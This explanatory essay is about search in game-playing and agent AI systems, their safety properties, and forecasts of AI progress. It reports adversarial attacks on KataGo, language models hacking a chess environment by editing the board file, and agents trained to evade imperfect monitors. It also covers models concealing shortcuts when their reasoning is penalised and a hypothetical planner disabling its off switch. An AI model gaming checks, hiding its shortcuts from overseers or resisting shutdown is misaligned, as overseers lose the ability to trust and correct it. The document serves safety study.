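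The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing before the result was settled, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack also works on KataGo without the patch.

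| KataGo's search visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, while the adversary loses to amateurs. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Each of the last two figures has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance.

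People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick to beat several other leading Go programs.

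### Why more search helped only partly

KataGo's value network evaluates these rings incorrectly. In the games it lost, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

Search can correct this mistake only if it reaches positions where the ring is lost, or so nearly lost that the network evaluates them correctly. A search that tried three moves in every position could cover every line to a depth of seven moves with 4,096 visits, and fourteen moves with 10 million. About 2,400 times as much search would only double the depth, and a trap that closes after 20 moves would still be out of reach. The real search is less even and follows some lines much further, but the policy network determines which ones, and it may give the saving move a low probability.

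Averaging over positions doesn't solve the problem either. Errors cancel out only if they point in different directions, and most positions KataGo searches contain the same ring, so the network makes the same mistake in all of them.

Cutting a system's search to make it safer can also make it easier to exploit. Without search, KataGo is weaker, though still comparable to one of the top 100 European players, and it loses every game to the adversary. Any limit on search would also need regular revision, because Jones's results on Hex suggest that a better-trained network can make up for a smaller search.

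### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring trick was under way. The original adversary then almost never won, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a later version of this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each one and gave the defenders 65,536 visits per move.

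| Defence | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions that people had set up | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training the attacker and the defender in turn | 42% |
| A transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% |

In the second defence, the defender learned to beat every earlier attacker but remained vulnerable to small variations on their attacks. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. People can defend against the variations as easily as the original attacks, so the network had apparently not learned the general idea.

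The third result suggests that convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits the mistake.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues, what they call the attack probability was 23.91% for this network, compared with 70.44% for a convolutional one. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that defending against a fixed attack is easy. Both networks had learned from human games, so the convolutional network's high attack probability suggests that self-play isn't the only cause of the vulnerability.

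End-to-end learned agents have no obvious advantage here. Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. Go should have been easier to defend, because an attacker can only make legal moves.

### AlphaZero and the off switch

AlphaZero optimises strongly for winning, but it never tries to stop anyone from switching it off. A sceptic about AI risk could infer that strong optimisation need not lead to self-preservation.

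AlphaZero is a counterexample to the claim that every strong optimiser protects itself. But its search tree contains only board positions and its only actions are legal moves, so it cannot represent the computer being off or change how likely that is.

Suppose programmers changed the game so that an operator switches the program off in 10% of games, an interrupted game counts as a failure to win, and the program can use one move to disable the switch. A program that wins 80% of uninterrupted games would win 72% overall if it left the switch alone and 80% if it disabled it. Unless using that move lowered the win rate by more than eight percentage points, the same search would now favour disabling the switch, even though its selection rule has no term for survival.

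However, the search's choice depends on how interrupted games are scored. If an interrupted game counted as 0.8 of a win, both choices would be worth 80%, and touching the switch would not raise the expected score.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. They say a chess program has a goal, because it prefers winning to losing, but its knowledge and affordances are limited to the board. For this reason, they think people might be able to run narrow agents safely. They expect self-preservation to emerge from almost any goal in broad agents. AlphaZero's record fits both this view and the sceptic's equally well, so it provides little evidence about agents that know they can be switched off.

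*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. The models had the same goal as a chess program but more ways to act. OpenAI's o3 won no games by normal play, but it hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

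AlphaZero is far better at chess than o3 but could not have done this. The experiment suggests that this kind of behaviour depends more on what an agent knows and can access than on how well it plays the game. It did not test self-preservation.

### Objectives that a network learns for itself

AlphaZero's search mostly maximises the value network's learned estimate, so people specified less of its objective than it seems. When KataGo lost to the ring trick, its search efficiently pursued positions that the network had wrongly rated as won.

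A trained network might also run its own internal search in pursuit of its own objective. Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out this concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches through possible weights for a network that performs well, so they call the training algorithm the base optimiser. If the resulting network also searches for ways to achieve some goal, they call it a mesa-optimiser. Its goal may differ from the one the programmers trained it for, and they call the problem of making the two match inner alignment.

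Suppose every maze in training has a green door at its exit. A network that learns to go to green doors earns the same reward as one that learns to go to exits. The programmers can't tell which one they have trained until they try a maze where the green door is away from the exit.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the Sokoban network they studied has an objective of its own, which makes this concern less hypothetical. But the network is small and the game is simple, so this is weak evidence about how common such objectives are in large models.

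If a network does contain a general search, perhaps researchers could change what it searches for. John Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget The Search". Another post, *the pointer resolution problem*, breaks the proposal into steps. Researchers would find the network's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then find its search process and set that concept as the target.

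The equivalent change is easy in a hand-written search. A programmer can make a chess program aim for the most pawns instead of checkmate by changing the code that scores a finished game. But the program's networks would guide the search badly until they were retrained. An internal search probably depends on similar guidance, so a new target might make it much less capable.

The proposal also needs tools that can reliably find the right concept, and the network's version of that concept may be too fuzzy to serve as a target. The network may not have a separate search to redirect. If a model generates ten good plans and picks one, the quality of the chosen plan comes mostly from how the plans were generated, not from the final choice. Bush and colleagues changed a Sokoban network's route by altering its activations, but did not change its goal.

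### How each design exploits a flawed objective

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 gets the top score through a mistake in the evaluator. A search of 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding one. A search of 100,000 will almost certainly find one and return it, because the search keeps the highest-scoring candidate. Past a certain point, more search therefore makes the real result worse. AlphaZero avoids this problem because the rules of chess define winning exactly, but AlphaEvolve has found loopholes in its evaluators.

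A search can also exploit errors in a learned world model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a planner can find "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality. They attribute this to overconfident models, because a model that accounted for its own uncertainty would give such plans a lower score.

In an end-to-end agent, most of the optimization pressure comes from training. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the reward is 1 and the penalty is 2, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time if it breaks the rule and 50% if it doesn't. Breaking the rule then gives a higher expected return whenever the monitor catches fewer than 20% of violations.

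Baum argues that further training can make the agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. The agent may come to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of evidence about what people want.

An explicit planner with the same rewards would break the rule too. But programmers can remove a forbidden action from a planner's options, just as AlphaZero's code discards illegal moves. This works only if a program can recognise the action, which is easy for an illegal chess move but much harder for a misleading answer to a customer.

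Developers may also be getting better at training language models not to cheat. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) discusses a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### What people can read

A program like AlphaZero can list every position it examined, along with each position's visit count and average value. The visit counts determine the move, so this record always includes the basis for the choice.

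An engineer who reads the search tree still can't see why the network gave some positions such high values. KataGo's trees correctly recorded that its network predicted a win, but they didn't show why KataGo was about to lose. A tree of 10 million positions is also too large for anyone to read in full, and MuZero's trees contain hidden states instead of board positions.

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning, which can explain a choice in a way that a search tree doesn't. But the network writes this record itself, so training can change what the record includes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

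Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

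If these measures track the same shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the model's reasoning would have seen a fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that the problem was shrinking. But the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

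Training can't have this effect on the record of a tree search, because hand-written code produces that record. The record is therefore a more dependable account of what a system considered than written reasoning is, though written reasoning contains more information about why.

### Designs that keep planning explicit for safety

LeCun wants to build safety into the design of AI systems. In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) describes a planner that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, then looks for the action sequence with the lowest total cost. The total includes a task cost and guardrail costs, which apply to every predicted state. The planner could use MCTS or several other methods. LeCun (2024) says such systems should be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", and the slides of LeCun (2026) keep the same structure.

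Suppose a robot can fetch a cup by a 10-second route on which it would bump into a child, or by a clear 14-second route. It chooses the route with the lower total penalty. Each second adds 1, and the guardrail adds 100 for a collision. The short route totals 110 and the long one 14, so the robot takes the long one. A guardrail that checked only the final state would miss the collision. If the programmers had set the collision penalty at 3, the short route would total 13 and the robot would take it.

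People can read these costs and change them without retraining the whole system, which is an advantage over an end-to-end agent. But if the world model fails to predict the collision, the guardrail adds no cost and the short route still costs 10. KataGo had the exact rules of Go and still lost because one of its learned parts was wrong. LeCun's planner would also have to learn how the world works. LeCun's slides suggest planning for the worst case when the outcome is uncertain, but that helps only if the model's predictions reflect that uncertainty, and KataGo was more than 99% confident when it was wrong.

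Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The system could act as a guardrail for a separate agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A program would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit.

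Scientist AI is meant to average over all plausible theories. If two theories fit the data equally well, and one predicts a 10% chance of harm while the other predicts none, it should estimate a 5% chance. An ordinary network might learn only the harmless theory and predict no risk. Bengio and colleagues expect these estimates to get more accurate with more computation, but they acknowledge that a real system might omit some important theories. As of their 2025 paper, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories about particular domains.

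The guardrail is an evaluator, so an agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes is searching for the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent. The KataGo results suggest that even this may not be enough, since a very weak player beat a very strong one. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls.

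Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later paper from Bengio's organisation LawZero and several universities, argues formally that the predictor would not develop goals of its own, but accepts that people could still use it inside an agent.

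### A language-model agent inside the search loop

AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof Nexus already put general language models inside a search loop. These models can contain information about computers, evaluators and off switches, so they lack the protection AlphaZero provided by having no information about anything beyond the board. Whether a model acts on this information depends on its training and on what it can access.

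The search loop limits what the model can do if the model can only submit a proof or a program and the evaluator runs in isolation. If the model can also run commands or use the internet, it can act outside the search, and the loop's list of candidates no longer includes everything the system might do.

A capable model may also exploit a flawed evaluator more efficiently. An evolutionary loop can find a loophole by trying many variations, but a model that can read the evaluator's code might find it on its first attempt.

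Reducing the size of the outer search does less to limit a system whose model can try out ideas in its written reasoning. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it also wrote its own simulators and search programs. A limit would have to cover the model's total computation and its tools as well as the number of candidates.

The search loop still makes the system easier to inspect, because hand-written code can record every submission and score, as well as commands and network requests. Investigators can compare this record with the model's own explanation and look for shortcuts that it didn't mention. But none of this requires search, and an end-to-end agent can have the same log, restricted tools and isolated evaluator.

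## Forecasts drawn from these systems and how they turned out

The urgency of these safety questions depends partly on how soon general agents arrive. People have used game-playing and theorem-proving systems to forecast this for more than a decade, and some of their forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

### Go

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a program would beat a top professional without a handicap in "maybe ten years". The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that year that Go programs had been improving by about one dan (an amateur grade) per year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later.

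*Learning to Play* also reports that experts expected to wait at least ten years, but it describes the programs as stuck at strong amateur level. People who disagreed about the trend still gave the same estimate, so "ten years" was probably more a round number than a calculation. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, made a similar forecast in 2007, and it was nearly right.

Bostrom's extrapolation failed because its data came from programs without deep neural networks. In the 2016 tournament, adding the policy and value networks to a version of AlphaGo that had only rollouts and tree search raised its rating by more than 1,400 Elo points, a gain nobody could have predicted from the earlier trend.

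Forecasters adjusted quickly after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016. By the eve of the Lee Sedol match, participants on two public forecasting sites put AlphaGo's chances at about 65%.

### What researchers expected next

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, soon after the match. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put many of the same questions to 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The dates in the table are those by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of success.

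| Milestone | Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | About 2034 (2016 survey) | AlphaGo Zero's first run used 4.9 million games, roughly 100 times Lee Sedol's lifetime total |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | About 2050 (2016 survey) | Two systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 contest |
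| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose the theorems too | About 2060 (2016 survey), about 2045 (2023 survey) | Models prove such theorems, but people still pose most of the problems |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input | About 2050 (2023 survey) | AI helped to solve two in 2026, though a mathematician guided the work on at least one |

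The Go question is about how efficiently a program learns, and its date is still years away. The mathematical forecasts gave dates that were far too late. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, two months before Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. Alpöge had guided Claude's search for ideas, so the Riemann proof doesn't meet the survey's condition of no further human input.

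If the chance of success is the same every year, a forecast of 50% within 27 years implies about a 7% chance of success in the first three (1 − 2<sup>−3/27</sup>). One such result could be bad luck for the forecasters. Several surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck, though they aren't independent, because better language models caused most of them.

The forecasts erred in both directions. In 2016 the median forecast for a robot that folds laundry as fast as a shop employee was 5.6 years, but no such robot existed when that time ran out in early 2022. The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely success was by given years, and the other half when success would reach given probabilities. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first wording gave a median of 34 years and the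 second 17. Halving the 27-year forecast would still have left it more than ten years too late.

The surveys also show that researchers' expectations of general AI barely changed during the years that produced AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. The forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which researchers expected several near-term milestones sooner than before but still put human-level machine intelligence at 2060. They apparently treated superhuman play at Go as evidence only about games, which in hindsight was mostly right, but they were slower to see what language models would make possible.

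### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, exchanged probabilities that an AI system would reach gold under contest conditions at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano published the forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

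Systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the outcome. Yudkowsky had given this a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so Christiano had agreed in advance to credit Yudkowsky with one bit of evidence, a factor of two, if it happened. If no system had won gold, the factor would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. But Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely. An online prediction market on the same question did better than either of them, trading at between 40% and 58% in its early days.

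Christiano had also given 4% to a system solving the hardest problem. He defined this as Problem 6, or as Problem 3 if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024 AlphaProof solved Problem 6, but it was an algebra problem and Problem 3 was combinatorics, so Problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof didn't solve it. In 2025 both companies' models missed Problem 6. Christiano was right by his own definition, but he would have been wrong under a slightly different one, ignoring the three days AlphaProof was allowed.

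He had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise to far greater abilities, from 30% to about 50%. He also warned that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

The evidence is weaker still because the problems vary in difficulty from year to year. A former olympiad medallist replied to Christiano that a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 problems without being able to attempt the sixth. Over four contests, a system needed only one favourable year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that 2025 was such a year. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. No problem was of intermediate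 difficulty, where solving it could have shown an improvement.

How the models won is more informative than the medal. Language models won the gold, and Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the result did not come from "narrow, task-specific methodology". Christiano had expected a gold to be evidence that progress depends more on engineering effort than on the smooth scaling of machine learning, which would have fitted a win by a specially built system like AlphaProof. The outcome therefore supports his planned update towards earlier powerful AI better than his update towards a hard takeoff.

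### AlphaGo Zero and the "foom" debate

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about whether one small AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". AlphaGo Zero revived the argument in October 2017.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) thought the program supported his side of the debate. AlphaGo Zero discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and played better. A single laboratory had done this with a simple design, without buying specialised components from other companies. In about two years, programs had gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing all of them, without any AI system improving itself. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo, and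 said that reality had been more extreme than his own position.

Yudkowsky described AlphaGo Zero as "built entirely out of neural nets", which overlooks the hand-written tree search. The omission only slightly weakens his argument, since the search is also simple and general.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more general tool, like sorting algorithms or linear regression, which also give superhuman performance on narrow tasks. He said that programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and that the hard part is managing the complexity. He therefore considered one more tool almost no evidence about general AI, which he had estimated might take centuries at past rates of progress. His earlier post about Go, *How Different AGI Software*, argued that large jumps in innovation are rare and that most value comes from many small improvements. He also proposed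 testing his view by looking at how complex the strongest broad systems turn out to be.

Hanson was right about AlphaGo Zero itself. Its network only learned to play Go, and broad agents came from a different source. But he does worse on his own test, because language models, the strongest broad systems so far, have a basic design that can be described in a paragraph, and nobody assembled them from separate tools for law, chemistry and translation.

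He expected general AI to be slow to arrive because people would have to build and manage its complexity. Training now does most of the building and managing, though he could fairly answer that a language model is still complex, with that complexity in billions of weights and an enormous amount of text.

Yudkowsky was right that a simple architecture could achieve a lot, and he later wrote that general systems had needed even less architectural complexity than he expected. He was wrong to treat human knowledge as something AI could discard, because language models got their breadth by learning from human writing. His point about a single laboratory pulling far ahead has held up poorly, at least in mathematics. Google and OpenAI solved the same five olympiad problems in 2025, and Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result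 about two months after OpenAI's.

Neither man discussed language models in this exchange, so each drew his conclusion from a system that turned out not to be the main route to generality. They mainly disagreed about what happens when an AI system improves itself, which AlphaGo Zero couldn't test.

### Current forecasts

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". They accept that training on human data made language models highly general. According to Physics World (2025), Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that the deepest question for AI is how it can learn to solve problems for itself, and that supplying existing human knowledge doesn't answer it. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* presents Silver and Sutton's essay as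 a successor to "The Bitter Lesson".

AlphaZero is the best precedent for this forecast, but it had unlimited experience and an exact result for every game. The broad agents of 2025 and 2026 all started from human text, and nobody has shown that an agent can become similarly broad without it. The forecast gives no date, and "predominantly" has no agreed measure, so it will be hard to score.

Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company chose Google as its computing provider in June and is trying to build an AI that teaches itself. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts the company's value at $5 billion and says it wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. The valuation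 shows that investors take the forecast seriously, but it isn't evidence that the methods will work outside games.

Sutton has co-founded a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep learning as it acts. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. If the hypothesis is right, it would be hard to repeat AlphaZero's success by building a better simulator. Silver and Sutton share a forecast, but their companies could test different versions of it.

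Other forecasters expect general agents to come from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They think that skills like planning, noticing mistakes and trying another approach will carry over to other work. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* takes a strong version of this view and argues that little of fundamental importance would remain once AI could beat people at mathematics. The forecast about the medal was correct, but the larger claim is still unsettled.

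Sceptics predict that progress will continue where there is a way to check answers and stall elsewhere. *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Thore Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo, has started a company of the same name. It quotes one of the company's co-founders as saying that models' arguments "basically can't be trusted".

Agents' abilities in late 2026 fit both forecasts fairly well. Agents did best in mathematics, software verification and puzzle games, which all have clear criteria for success, and fell short on Epoch AI's own work, which mostly lacks them. But GPT-6 Astra's success on the First Proof problems without a proof checker suggests that some ability carries over from checked to unchecked mathematics.

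A better test would give successive models the same set of hard-to-check tasks, because a single set of results can't show a trend. If skills carry over from mathematics and code, scores on those tasks should rise as models improve in those two fields, perhaps after a delay. If the sceptics are right, the gap between the two kinds of task should keep growing.

### How far one finding should move a forecast

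Forecasts also depend on what limits today's systems. One possibility is that engineered search is the bottleneck, so progress on hard problems waits for people to design better searches. Another is that model quality is the bottleneck, and a simple loop will do once the model is good enough. The experiments in which a plain loop matched an engineered hybrid favour model quality, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

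new odds = old odds × (probability of the finding if model quality is the bottleneck / probability if engineered search is)

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a forecaster gives a 50% chance that model quality is the bottleneck and a 50% chance that search is. She thinks a match between the two systems would be 80% likely if the bottleneck were model quality and 30% likely if it were search. Observing a match would therefore favor model quality by a ratio of about 2.7 and raise her belief in it to 73%.

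That change is too large. The plain loop ran only on problems the hybrid had already solved, so a match would be fairly likely even if search were the bottleneck. If she raises the probability of a match in that case from 30% to 50%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.6 and her belief reaches only 62%.

She should also count other findings, including those that favour search.

| Finding | Probability if model quality is the bottleneck | Probability if engineered search is | Ratio |
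|---|---|---|---|
| A plain loop matches the hybrid on problems the hybrid had solved | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Smaller models solve none of these problems, even when one has AlphaProof as a tool | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| AlphaEvolve does clearly worse without its evolutionary loop | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 2.16, which takes her from 50% to 68%. Someone who started at 20% would reach 35%, and someone who started at 80% would reach 90%, so they would still disagree. The multiplication also overstates the change, since the top two findings come from the same nine problems in one study.

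The calculation leaves out the possibility that checkers are the bottleneck. Every system in these experiments kept its checker, so the plain loop's success is just as likely if checkers are the bottleneck as if model quality is. If the forecaster starts with 40% for model quality, 40% for search and 20% for checkers, the first finding in the table changes these to 47%, 29% and 24%. The finding appears to support scaling, but it also slightly strengthens the sceptic's case about checkers.

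If model quality is the main bottleneck, general agents should arrive roughly as fast as models improve, because an existing search loop can use a better model immediately. If the bottleneck is instead engineered search, progress could be slower, especially if each field needs its own design. It could also be more sudden, because a good new design would work immediately with existing models.

Suppose the expected wait for general agents is 4 years in the first case and 10 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the average wait is 7 years. If their probabilities are 68% and 32%, it is 5.9 years. The three findings together therefore shorten this forecast by about a year, which is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. The two bottlenecks also affect each other. AlphaEvolve, an engineered hybrid, cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so better search can speed up model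 development.

### Why doubts about bare networks don't imply a long wait

People who doubt that neural networks alone can become general agents often conclude that such agents are a long way off. This follows only if hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit search will be slow to build.

Two forecasters could agree that neural networks alone have a 5% chance of becoming general agents within ten years, and that otherwise it will take a hybrid, but still give very different overall forecasts. If one gives hybrids a 60% chance of succeeding in that time, her total is 5% + 95% × 60%, or 62%. If the other gives hybrids a 10% chance, his total is 14.5%. The difference comes entirely from how quickly they think people can build the rest of the system.

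Progress in fields where answers can be checked gives some support to optimistic forecasts. AlphaEvolve came less than two years after FunSearch. AlphaProof came more than six years after AlphaZero, but language models first had to become good enough to suggest proof steps. In both cases, most of the search method already existed, and better models made it useful for harder problems.

A sceptic can still defend the slow premise with Hanson's argument about many small improvements, because a hybrid that needs hundreds of separate parts could take decades. The missing part might also be something nobody knows how to build, such as the innate understanding of objects and causes that Marcus wants, or a reliable check on work like teaching and management. These arguments are about the missing part, so evidence that bare networks fail doesn't support them.

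Models may also write some of the simulators and search programs, as GPT-6 Astra did for the ARC-AGI-3 games, though those games are small and have fixed rules.
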